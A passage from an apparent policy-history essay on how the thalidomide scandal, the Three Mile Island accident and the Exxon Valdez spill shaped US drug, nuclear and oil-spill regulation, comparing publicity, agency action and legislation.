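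In February 1962, *Time* published an article, "Sleeping Pill Nightmare", that gave thalidomide's American brand name. The *New York Times* reported Taussig's findings on April 12, on page 37. Taussig also spoke to doctors and members of Congress. But the FDA issued no public warning, and most Americans still had not heard of the drug.

One of them was Sherri Chessen, who presented a children's television programme in Arizona. She became pregnant in early May and was taking a sedative her husband had brought back from England. The sedative was thalidomide under its British name, and Britain had withdrawn it five months earlier.

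Thalidomide should have been a poor focusing event by Birkland's criteria. The harm built up over years, so Carpenter and Sin class it with "slowly materializing epidemics" rather than instantaneous disasters. Merrell and the FDA also knew about it more than seven months before most of the public did. Merrell used that time much as Birkland would expect, telling the FDA that the evidence was doubtful and that the doctors had been informed. The FDA had no way of knowing that most of them had not been. But Merrell lost this advantage in July, because Senate staff took the story to the newspapers first.

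### Kefauver's stalled bill

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly. In 1959 he opened hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. The hearings turned up other complaints. According to Swann, a former drug company executive criticised the industry's advertising and added that, worse still, some of the products did not work.

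In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have weakened drug patents to lower prices and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers fought it, and the White House did not support it.

Morton Mintz, the reporter who later broke the thalidomide story, writes in Nieman Reports that opponents gutted Kefauver's bill in June 1962, in a secret meeting Kefauver knew nothing about. Mintz blames the drug industry's allies in the Senate, most of them Republicans, but officials in John F. Kennedy's Democratic administration had also backed a weaker substitute. Kefauver protested, but the bill seemed finished. In Kingdon's terms, he had a proposal and had spent three years promoting it, but no policy window was open.

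### From the front page to the statute

Kefauver's staff had noticed Taussig's warnings. They saw that a story about deformed babies could frighten a public that had ignored years of hearings on drug prices, and that Kelsey could be its central character. They leaked the story to the *Washington Post*.

The story might still have gone unpublished, since one *Post* reporter turned down the tip. An editor who wanted an interviewer with "a capacity for outrage" then gave it to Mintz, who had never written about drugs or the FDA. The article ran at the top of the front page on July 15, 1962, beside a photograph of Kelsey and with a headline calling her a "heroine". Mintz opened with the "armless and legless children" whose births Kelsey's stubbornness had prevented. Newspapers across the country picked up the story.

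Chessen read about thalidomide in her local paper the next day, and her doctor confirmed that she had been taking it. He arranged an abortion, and she told her story to the *Arizona Republic* to warn other women. The paper ran the story on its front page on July 23 without naming her. The hospital then cancelled the abortion because the county attorney might prosecute. She travelled to Sweden for the abortion and lost her anonymity and her television job. Photographs of affected European children also circulated in the American press that summer, but *Scientific American* credits Kelsey and Chessen with making the subject feel personal to Americans.

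Mintz's article described a disaster that a government official had prevented, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the existing law worked. The news that followed made that hard to believe. *Senate Hearing on Thalidomide Called by Sen. Humphrey* records that the FDA announced on July 30 that 1,229 doctors had received thalidomide samples. On August 1, seventeen days after the *Post* article, Senator Hubert Humphrey held a hearing on the FDA. The hearing revealed that Merrell had given American doctors about 2.5 million pills, supposedly for research, which Mintz calls a promotional stunt. Although Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, the law had allowed Merrell to distribute it this way, and it reached thousands of homes.

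Kennedy told the press the same day that Americans should check their medicine cabinets, and he asked Congress for a stronger law. According to *President Proposes Stronger Drug Laws*, he said "we ought to be tougher" about the experimental use of unapproved drugs. A week later he gave Kelsey the government's highest award for a career civil servant. The Senate approved a strengthened bill in August, both chambers passed the final version unanimously in early October, and Kennedy signed it on October 10. The statute, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments after Kefauver and its House sponsor, Oren Harris, became law 87 days after the *Post* article.

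### How many Americans the drug injured

The known American victims were few, though sources disagree on the number. Swann counts about 17 children, about ten injured by Merrell's pills and about seven by thalidomide from abroad. Mintz's figure of ten, which covers only Merrell's pills, fits this count. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) also gives 17, compared with more than 2,500 in Germany. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide*, however, attributes all 17 to Merrell's trials. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, give a total of 12 without saying how they counted.

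Even the count of 17 affected children may be too low. Between 15,000 and 20,000 Americans took the drug in Merrell's trials, and estimates of how many were pregnant range from at least 207 to more than 600. The law that let Merrell distribute the pills did not require doctors to record who received them or to check on those patients afterwards, so nobody could trace every pregnancy or establish the full harm. The counts of affected children also leave out stillbirths. Lost Women of Science (2024) lists an organisation of American survivors and a 2023 book by Jennifer Vanderbes on the drug's "hidden victims".

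### What Congress passed and what it left out

The best-known provision required companies to prove that a new drug was effective, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. As the FDA came to interpret it, this meant randomised trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) lists the other main changes:

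- The FDA had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, and had 180 days to decide. Silence no longer counted as approval.
- People in drug trials had to give informed consent.
- Companies had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale.
- The FDA could set manufacturing standards and had to inspect factories regularly. It also took over the regulation of prescription drug advertising.
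- The FDA had to go back and check whether drugs it had approved as safe between 1938 and 1962 actually worked.

New rules on drug trials took effect in February 1963. A company had to give the FDA a detailed plan, including the qualifications of its investigators, and keep reporting its findings. The investigators had to record how much of the drug they received and which patients took it. Under these rules, Merrell could not have given pills to more than 1,200 doctors while the FDA believed only a few dozen were involved.

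Kefauver's proposals to lower drug prices failed. A newspaper report of the Senate vote, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, called it a victory for him but noted that his price provision had been lost. Mintz writes that the industry disliked the pricing proposals far more than the rules on safety and effectiveness. The scandal also didn't help the case for the pricing proposals, because cheaper drugs would not have protected any children from thalidomide.

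The requirement to prove effectiveness had little more to do with thalidomide, but its supporters could attach it to the scandal more easily. In his August 1 statement, Kennedy asked for protection from "harmful or worthless drug products", as if these were a single problem. Birkland suggests that some vagueness about an event's meaning helps a bill pass, and this case fits his suggestion better than his own example of gun laws. Someone frightened by thalidomide could support the whole bill without asking which clauses would have stopped the drug.

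### Whether the law addressed the fault

Hooper and Henderson, writing in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that Congress used the tragedy to pass a law that had almost nothing to do with it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938, a power Kelsey relied on. Hooper and Henderson also quote two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have passed even the 1962 requirements, because standard animal tests would not have revealed the danger and trials of ordinary size could have missed it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* also notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals.

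Hooper and Henderson then argue that the effectiveness rule caused deaths by delaying or preventing useful drugs. They cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that approvals of new drugs after 1962 were 61 percent below his projection. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* reports a similar fall, from an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the following decade. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless, and the rule was meant to keep those off the market, but Peltzman concluded that it had not mainly removed bad drugs. Hooper and Henderson do not try to count the patients who were spared an ineffective treatment.

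They are right about the effectiveness rule but not about the whole law. Most of the known American victims were injured by pills from Merrell's loosely supervised trials, and the 1962 rules on trials dealt with that directly. The FDA says it drafted provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide, and Kefauver added them to his bill after the story broke. Ending automatic approval also mattered, because under the old rule thalidomide would have gone on sale if Kelsey had missed a deadline. Humphrey said at the time that only chance had kept it off the market.

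Hooper and Henderson also claim, citing a later colleague of Kelsey's, that she delayed the drug because she had lost some of Merrell's papers. A second-hand recollection from decades after the event is weak evidence against the documented gaps in Merrell's application and her request for data on pregnancy. Their claim that she did not discover the danger is better supported. She kept the application open long enough for doctors in Germany and Australia to discover it.

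### West Germany and Britain

By WETA's figures, West Germany had roughly 150 times as many thalidomide victims as the United States, but the United States reformed its drug law first. The amount of harm therefore did not determine how quickly the two governments acted.

West Germany's first national drug law took effect on August 1, 1961, less than four months before Grünenthal withdrew Contergan. Companies only had to register a drug, according to the *History* published by BfArM, the present German drug regulator. Simon (2013) calls the law inadequate from the start. Companies did not need approval for a drug, and they did not have to prove that it worked or state its side effects.

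Parliament amended the law in 1964 because of the Contergan case. Simon describes the main change as an automatic three-year prescription requirement. A legal opinion for the German health ministry also lists a new right for the federal health office to examine drugs. Parliament did not introduce licensing until 1976, in a law that took effect in 1978, sixteen years after the withdrawal. The scandal was not the only reason for that law, which also followed European Community directives, according to *Drug Regulation in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1986).

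Britain also had far more victims than the United States. It set up an expert committee in 1963 to review new drugs, but companies took part voluntarily, and Parliament did not pass a licensing law until the Medicines Act of 1968.

West Germany was slow to reform even though the disaster was highly visible there. Contergan had been a hugely popular sleeping pill, and the affected children were living in German towns. The United States already had a regulator that had reviewed the safety of new drugs since the 1938 Act, so Congress only had to strengthen an existing system, while West Germany still had to build one. Kefauver also had a bill in the Senate when the story broke, whereas the West German parliament had just finished a law that had taken many years to prepare, and legislators are probably reluctant to reopen a subject they have recently settled. The comparison is therefore good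 evidence that a large and visible disaster is not enough for quick reform, but it cannot show how much American publicity achieved by itself.

### Who deserves the credit

The timing of events in the United States is better evidence on that point. Kefauver's bill had almost no chance of passing in June 1962, but it became law in October. Thalidomide's effects had changed little in the meantime, but far more people knew about them. Time's *Medicine* (1962), written the week after the signing, credited the law's passage to the national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. Hooper and Henderson, who dislike the law, also think it would not have passed without the scandal.

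Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote the study of the 1938 Act, gives the FDA a larger role. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of his FDA history *Reputation and Power*, he documents how the agency's officials exploited opportunities to widen their influence. On this view, officials knew where their powers fell short and could supply the wording when Congress was ready to act, rather than simply carrying out what an angry public demanded. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's refusal was the "most vivid event" in building the FDA's reputation for keeping Americans safe. Legislators were probably more willing to give new powers to an agency that had just become famous for saving children.

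Neither the publicity nor the bill's supporters should get sole credit, because Kefauver's staff created much of the publicity. *Time* and the *New York Times* had already reported the danger with no visible effect on the bill. The story succeeded when Kefauver's staff, who wanted the bill passed, centered it on an official whom readers could admire and gave it to a newspaper that Congress read. If they had leaked the same story in 1958, before the hearings began, Congress would have had no Kefauver bill to revive. But three years of hearings had not won the bill a majority. The scandal and the preparation were probably both necessary, although a single case cannot prove it.

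The publicity also gave reporters new sources inside the FDA. Mintz says that employees who thought their superiors were approving drugs too hastily began to contact him, because they had at last found a journalist at a major newspaper who would listen. But public attention remained hard to get. Early in 1963 a Senate subcommittee published the FDA document behind the approval of the first birth control pill. It showed that only 132 women had taken the pill continuously for a year or more before the agency declared it safe. Mintz recalls that the press and the medical profession almost completely ignored the document.

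## Three Mile Island and nuclear safety rules

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water and overheated. It was the worst accident ever at a US commercial nuclear plant, but it caused no immediate deaths and no visible damage outside the plant. Congress did not respond with a law comparable to the 1962 drug law. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, changed its rules extensively, and the companies that ran nuclear plants set up an organisation to inspect the plants.

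### What happened inside the reactor

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so water must cover it at all times. Early that morning, a minor equipment failure in one of the station's two reactors caused a relief valve to open, and the valve then stuck open. Water escaped through it, but the control room had no clear indicator of the valve's position or of the water level around the fuel. The operators judged from other instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The water fell below the top of the fuel, and some of the fuel melted.

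Nobody realised at the time how badly the core was damaged. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history the NRC sponsored, describes how engineers lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982 and saw a pile of rubble. They found strong evidence of melted fuel only in 1985, and later estimated that about half the core had melted. Walker believes officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known this during the crisis.

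The containment building held, and so did the steel vessel around the core. Government scientists estimated in May 1979 that the radiation released would cause about one additional cancer death among people living within fifty miles. Most later studies found no measurable effect on health, but in 1997 researchers at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the data from one of them and concluded that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased. If most of the studies are right, the accident was close to a near miss.

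### Five days of contradictory news

Within hours, the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, declared a general emergency, which meant that the accident might endanger the public. A Harrisburg radio station reported trouble at the plant the same morning. The company and the NRC therefore had almost no time to agree on an account before they had to give one in public.

Official accounts of the accident kept changing. On Thursday, the day after it happened, officials said the danger to people outside the plant was over. On Friday, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children to leave the surrounding area. On Saturday, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told reporters about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor and a possible wider evacuation. Experts feared the bubble might explode, then decided it would not. President Jimmy Carter toured the control room on Sunday. By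 then, 300 to 500 journalists had come to the area.

Federal and state officials also disagreed openly about whether to give residents potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. Joseph Califano, the federal health secretary, wanted residents to have it, and the federal government sent about 236,000 bottles to Harrisburg. State health officials refused to hand them out because the measured radiation doses were far below the level at which the drug was recommended, and because they thought distributing it might cause panic. The *Washington Post* learned of Califano's advice and ran the headline "Power Firm, Pennsylvania Reject Anti-Cancer Medicine."

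Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident and asked it, among other things, whether officials and the press had kept the public properly informed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that they had not. It found serious problems with the sources of information, how they briefed the press and how the press reported what it heard, but no systematic attempt at a cover-up. Its task force on the public's right to information counted more reassuring statements than alarming ones in the news coverage. Much of the confusion in the news therefore came from confusion among the people reporters quoted.

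In a survey of 1,500 local households that summer, 57 percent said information from the governor had been useful, and the same share said this of information from the NRC. Only 11 percent found Metropolitan Edison's information useful, and 60 percent called it "totally useless".

Whether the company withheld information remained in dispute. Henry Myers, science adviser to a House committee, concluded that it had withheld signs of the accident's severity from the NRC and the state on the first day. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who led an inquiry for the NRC, instead blamed confusion and poor communication. Two of the five NRC commissioners were not convinced by his explanation. If Myers was right, the company had an information advantage for some hours, but it could not keep it with a general emergency under way and reporters at the gate.

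The public also learned what the NRC had been saying in private. The commissioners had taped their closed meetings during the crisis, and congressional committees demanded the transcripts. Representative Morris Udall's staff immediately gave them to reporters. In them, Hendrie compared himself and Thornburgh to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Some newspapers and senators took the transcripts as proof of deceit. Walker thinks this was unfair to officials who were trying to be honest without spreading rumours, but he agrees that the tapes recorded their uncertainty in full. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, said years later that people were most shaken by "seeing the men in white coats standing around and scratching their heads".

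Television crews had no pictures of the damaged fuel, but many Americans had just seen a fictional nuclear emergency in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller that opened in more than 600 cinemas on March 16, twelve days before the accident. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near accident at a nuclear plant, which the plant's owner dismisses as a routine malfunction. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. The nuclear industry had already sent news organisations information packs rebutting the film. Viewers could draw on the film to explain a frightening and largely invisible event, but its effect on opinion is hard to separate from the accident's because the first polls came after both.

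### What people thought before and after

In a 1956 poll, 69 percent of Americans said they would have "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. Opposition grew during the 1970s, as critics such as Ralph Nader and the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the industry's safety claims. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviewed more than forty polls from the months after the accident, reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one in a Harris poll in October 1978, down from three to one a few years earlier.

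Polls taken in the first days of April 1979 give different impressions of the accident's effect on public opinion, depending on the question asked and the date of the earlier poll used for comparison.

| Question | Before the accident | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you approve or disapprove of building more nuclear power plants?" (*New York Times*–CBS) | July 1977: 69% approve, 21% disapprove | 46% approve, 41% disapprove |
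| The same question about a plant "in your community" (*New York Times*–CBS) | July 1977: 55% approve, 33% disapprove | 38% approve, 56% disapprove |
| "how safe are nuclear power plants that produce electric power" (Harris) | October 1978: 64% very or somewhat safe, 28% not so safe | 67% very or somewhat safe, 30% not so safe |

The apparent steep drop in support in the first two rows is measured from polls taken almost two years before the accident. In October 1978 Harris also asked about a plant in people's own community, and found 56 percent opposed and 35 percent in favour, almost the same as the *New York Times* and CBS found after the accident. Different pollsters' results are never perfectly comparable, but most of the apparent change in attitudes to a local plant probably happened before the accident. The third row, whose baseline is only six months old, shows hardly any change.

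Support for building more plants fell after the accident. In regular Harris polls asking whether people "favor or oppose the building of more nuclear power plants", supporters led by 26 percentage points before the accident and by only one point at the lowest reading shortly after it. An early April Harris poll that Walker cites still had them ahead by 52 percent to 42. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared in the autumn, when Carter's commission published its report, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. No new accident had occurred in the autumn, so the report's publication and the coverage it received seem to have revived much of the original alarm.

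Resources suggests, much as Birkland does, that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed, which would help explain why opinion moved so little overall. Between 1978 and the summer of 1979, the share of people who were neutral towards the antinuclear movement fell by nine points, while the shares who sympathised with it and who criticised it both rose. The movement also became more active. On May 6 at least 65,000 people attended a rally in Washington, the largest demonstration against nuclear power the country had seen.

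Most Americans opposed closing the existing plants. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a Cambridge Reports poll in which 60 percent opposed closing them all and 23 percent were in favour. Stricter regulation was much more popular than closure. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent objected to further licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Officials who tightened the rules without giving up nuclear power were therefore doing roughly what most people said they wanted.

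Around the plant, by contrast, hostility grew. In April 1979, 69 percent of local residents approved of the government's handling of the accident, but by the following March only 32 percent did. Walker attributes the fall partly to the NRC transcripts and the critical reports, and partly to uncertainty about the plant and fear of radiation. That month about 500 people packed a fire hall in nearby Middletown to protest a plan to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building. They shouted "liar" and "murderer" at NRC staff, although the experts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' own, agreed the release would not harm anyone's health. The station's undamaged reactor did not restart until October 1985, after years of argument over the company's competence and honesty.

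### The Kemeny Commission

Carter announced his commission on April 5, 1979, eight days after the accident. He named John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, as chairman, and the White House avoided members with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission had six months to complete its work. Its members and staff took more than 150 depositions and gave Carter the report on October 30. The public received it the next day, when Senate and House subcommittees met jointly to discuss it, according to U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980).

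The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without the human failures, which were the main ones. The operators' training was shallow, and many undifferentiated alarms and badly placed instruments in the control room confused them. Everyone, including the NRC, had concentrated on whether machines would fail and had given little thought to the people running them. The commission also said that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety and could not, as then organised and staffed, provide an acceptable level of protection.

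The Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations, many of them about training, control rooms, emergency planning and sharing information between plants. The most controversial was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the Kemeny Commission's members. Ralph Nader complained that the report had "no teeth".

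A commission of this kind cannot change rules, but this one gave a national audience an account of the accident that came from neither the company nor the regulator, and it made inaction harder to defend. White House staff and federal agencies endorsed 38 of its 44 recommendations. In December, Carter removed Hendrie as NRC chairman, though Hendrie remained a commissioner.

### What needed Congress

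Congress had already given the NRC broad powers to license reactors and set safety requirements, so the agency needed new legislation only for reforms that went beyond those powers. Congress moved cautiously on those reforms.

The hardest problem was what to do about states that would not plan for an evacuation. The NRC could make an emergency plan a condition of a company's licence, but it could not order a state or county to write one. A state that opposed nuclear power could therefore block a plant by refusing to write a plan. In July 1979, less than four months after the accident, the Senate voted three times on letting the NRC provide plans for uncooperative states. The proposal failed narrowly each time because opponents regarded emergency planning as the states' responsibility.

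NRC inspectors found that Metropolitan Edison had committed 148 violations, and the agency fined the company a record $155,000. The fine would have been $725,000 without a legal cap on what the agency could collect. In June 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for each violation from $5,000 to $100,000 in a routine act authorising the NRC's budget. The same act tied new operating licences to emergency plans, but the NRC had begun work on its own emergency planning rule a year earlier.

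Carter also needed at least the consent of Congress to reorganise the NRC. His advisers disliked the proposal for a single administrator, and they reported that key members of Congress did not support it either. He sent Congress a milder plan that kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power, especially in an emergency.

### What the NRC did on its own

The NRC made most of the changes itself. It stopped issuing licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. Its staff produced a list of urgent reforms in less than four months, and in 1980 the agency combined the recommendations of the inquiries into an action plan.

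Some of the reforms were simple. NRC officials had struggled to reach the plant by telephone during the accident, so the agency installed dedicated lines between its headquarters and every operating reactor. It required companies to fit instruments that showed directly whether the relief valve was open. It also expanded a programme it had started in 1977 so that all operating plants had full-time inspectors. Senior operators had to meet stricter licensing requirements, and companies had to use simulators more in training.

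The emergency-planning rule affected more people. Before the accident, neither the state nor the company had been ready to move many residents. The NRC now defined two zones around each plant. Local authorities had to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles and for contaminated food within about fifty. In August 1980 the agency announced that it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan, and it told the owners of existing plants to develop adequate procedures. It recognised that states opposed to nuclear power could exploit the rule, and said it hoped they would cooperate.

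Walker writes that the NRC commissioners acted on emergency planning partly because they saw the need and partly because members of Congress kept complaining. Representative Toby Moffett, who chaired one of the subcommittees involved, accused the agency of "malign neglect". Hearings influenced safety rules even when Congress did not pass a law, because the NRC depended on Congress for its money and reputation. A study of bills and votes would not detect this influence.

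The new rules were expensive, and critics in the industry said they might end nuclear power. Companies had cancelled 28 plants by early 1985, some of them nearly finished. Falling demand for electricity, high interest rates and bad construction also contributed to the cancellations. Orders had been weak since the mid-1970s, so the decline began before Three Mile Island, but the accident made a recovery unlikely.

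### The industry's own inspectors

After the accident, nuclear executives saw that one badly run plant could ruin the reputation of every other plant, including those with good records. So within two weeks their companies had formed a committee to coordinate a response. The committee created a technical centre to study the accident and, in January 1980, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies provided INPO's first annual budget of $11 million.

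INPO set standards for running plants, inspected its members and rated them. It relied mainly on pressure from other executives, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". The companies wanted safer plants, but they also hoped that policing themselves would keep the NRC from intervening more closely in their management.

The clearest example of INPO's influence came in 1987, when operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were found to have been sleeping on duty. The NRC closed the reactor for two years, and INPO persuaded the company's board to replace its top executives. Serious lapses were thus still occurring after eight years of reform. Across the industry, however, emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation exposure all fell after the mid-1980s. Walker credits the reforms made after the accident, though older plants may also have improved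 as their staff gained experience.

### How important was the accident?

Birkland and Kahn found that Three Mile Island had modest political effects because the harm was invisible and people had already taken sides, and the polls support both reasons. Walker calls the accident "the single most important event" in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Birkland and Kahn looked at testimony and votes in Congress, while Walker looked at what the NRC required of plants and how their owners ran them.

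The Three Mile Island accident led to many congressional hearings but little legislation. It also led to agency rules that affected operator training, control room design, fault reporting and evacuation planning at every nuclear plant in the country. Almost none of these changes required a recorded vote in Congress. A measure that counts only congressional action would therefore overstate the importance of thalidomide relative to Three Mile Island, because Congress had to act before the FDA could properly control drug trials, while the NRC already had most of the authority it needed.

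The difference in what they counted does not fully resolve the disagreement. Walker was the NRC's own historian, and although the agency gave him full independence, an agency historian would naturally pay more attention to regulations than to elections. He also compared the accident with other events in nuclear regulation, where the agency usually wrote the rules, while Birkland compared it with disasters in other fields. And if "important" means changing who controlled nuclear policy, Baumgartner and Jones's date of 1974 is more convincing than 1979, because the accident mainly affected how an existing regulator used its powers.

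The NRC had done much less after an earlier, similar malfunction that most of the public did not know about. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and events began much as they later would at Three Mile Island, until an operator closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The NRC and Babcock and Wilcox, the manufacturer of both reactors, knew about the incident but did not effectively warn other plants. Both also received drafts of a report by Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which explained how instruments could mislead operators during a small leak, and neither pursued it. The Kemeny Commission concluded that warnings based on Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident in Pennsylvania. Publicity does not explain the whole difference in response, because the Ohio reactor escaped serious damage, and a ruined core would have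 alarmed engineers even without public attention. But the NRC already had the information it needed in 1977, and it set up an office to search reports from operating plants for such warnings only after Three Mile Island.

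## Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could tighten its safety rules without a new law. The main dispute in oil-spill policy, over who should pay for the damage, could only be settled by legislation because Congress had set the limits on what a spiller owed. Congress had been trying to replace those limits since 1975 and had failed every time. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. Seventeen months later, President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

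Birkland argues that public outrage over the spill's visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. Whether the spill had that much effect depends on what had been blocking the bill.

### Fourteen years of failed bills

Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee and sponsored the bill that became the Act. In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Jones (1989) went through the earlier failed attempts at legislation one by one while the latest bill was still before the House.

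When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, several federal and state laws governed liability for oil spills. After a tanker wreck off Britain in 1967 and an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, Congress made spillers liable for cleanup costs but capped a ship's liability at $14 million. It later created separate funds, each with its own limits, for oil from the Alaskan pipeline, for offshore ports and for offshore drilling. The *Exxon Valdez* was carrying pipeline oil, so the spiller owed up to $14 million whether or not it was at fault, and the pipeline fund paid any remaining claims up to a total of $100 million. Doyle and Jacobs (2019) report in *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes* that the cleanup eventually cost more than $2 billion. Coastal states had also passed their own laws, and Maine's set no limit on liability.

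In 1975 President Gerald Ford's administration proposed a single national system. The version that Jones's committee approved the next year would have charged oil companies up to three cents a barrel to build a $200 million fund. The fund would compensate victims when their losses exceeded the spiller's liability or when the spiller was unknown. In return, the bill would override, or pre-empt, state liability laws. Its supporters argued that shippers and insurers needed one predictable set of rules, and that nobody would insure a ship against unlimited claims. States with stricter laws doubted that the federal system would protect them as well.

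Pre-emption remained the main obstacle for the next fourteen years. The House passed a bill in five of the seven Congresses between 1975 and 1988, and the Senate passed one twice, but the two chambers never agreed on a text.

Timing and politics also held back the oil bill. In 1978 the Senate acted only ten days before the session ended, too late for a conference committee of both chambers to negotiate a common version. In 1980 the House passed a bill that covered both oil and hazardous waste, but public alarm about Love Canal had made waste the more urgent subject. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions, and the rest became Superfund, a name that supporters of the oil bill had first used for their own fund. President Ronald Reagan's administration then opposed the oil bill until 1984.

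The two sides came closest in 1986. The House bill now let states keep their own compensation funds. The Senate bill, by George Mitchell of Maine, left every state law in force and put no limit on a shipowner's liability. Negotiations failed in the last minutes of the session. Congress did approve a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance a national fund, but the tax could not take effect until Congress also passed a liability law. Congress missed its first deadline for passing one and extended it to the end of 1990.

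Large spills had not ended the deadlock. In December 1976 the *Argo Merchant* grounded off Nantucket and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons. The *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, about six times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* later did, and a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 spilled at least 125 million. The two largest spills happened abroad, and the *Argo Merchant* was in international waters. If the amount of oil had been decisive, Congress would have passed a law by 1980. Some of the bill's frustrated backers predicted that passing it would take a catastrophic spill.

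On March 16, 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* hit the reef, Jones reintroduced his bill as H.R. 1465. Representative Robert Davis, a Michigan Republican, said Congress should act before a major spill happened, according to *Great Expectations*, a review of that Congress's environmental work (Wallenberg, 1991).

### What people saw in Alaska

The ship struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound soon after midnight. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed at 12:26 that it was hard aground and leaking oil. The mayor of Valdez, a town of about 4,000 people, learned of the big spill at six in the morning, when the manager of the local public radio station phoned him. This comes close to meeting Birkland's criterion of simultaneous knowledge, and it gave Exxon almost no head start.

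Oil spread along 1,300 miles of shoreline. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2015) recalls pictures of dark oil spreading over the water, birds and sea otters coated in it, and workers in plastic suits trying to clean rocks. In *Spill sparks reform, leaves lasting scar*, Notthoff says he thinks such images made the public remember the spill, and that no other spill had led to so much reform at the national, state and local level.

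Even here, most of the dead animals were out of sight. People recovered about 36,000 dead seabirds, but researchers estimated that between 250,000 and 580,000 had died. To estimate how many carcasses had drifted away, they killed 219 birds, dipped them in oil, fitted them with radio transmitters and tracked them across the sound. A few photographs of oiled otters showed the public the kind of harm, though not its extent, without an expert to interpret them.

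Kahn found that the *Exxon Valdez* received far more newspaper coverage than its volume of oil would predict. The setting probably helped, since the oil reached a nearly untouched American coast. Birkland argues that live television made the difference, but the Santa Barbara blowout gives some reason to question this. It happened twenty years earlier, yet Jones writes that television brought it into American living rooms, and Congress passed a water-pollution law the following year. Birkland's argument is more convincing for a remote shore in Alaska than for Santa Barbara, which is close to Los Angeles. In 1969, pictures from Alaska might have arrived late or not at all.

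The spill also had an obvious culprit. The tanker carried its owner's name, so every report of the accident named Exxon. Federal investigators blamed, among other things, a tired and overworked third mate, Hazelwood's "impairment from alcohol" and Exxon's failure to provide a rested and sufficient crew. These were failings by the ship's officers and the company, so nobody could plausibly call the accident an act of nature.

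The spill's first political effects appeared within weeks, in a separate dispute over oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Just before the spill, a Senate committee had approved a bill to allow drilling there. Wallenberg writes that by April people generally recognised that the spill had slowed the bill and perhaps killed it. The spill had also given opponents of drilling a national audience.

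### Delay that backfired

The liability bill moved forward, but the argument over state law continued after the spill. On June 21, 1989, three months after the accident, Jones again asked his committee to override state liability laws, and it agreed by 26 votes to 16. The spill had just shown how small the federal limits were, but most of the committee still preferred a national system to leaving the states free to go further.

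Starting two days later, three more ship accidents within 24 hours spilled about 290,000 gallons of oil off Rhode Island, 307,000 gallons into the Delaware River and roughly 250,000 gallons near Houston. All were far smaller than the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but they happened in busy waters near large populations, and people in Philadelphia or Houston could no longer regard oil spills as Alaska's problem. After the committee vote, Jones and other House leaders decided to bring forward a larger bill that covered prevention and emergency response as well as compensation.

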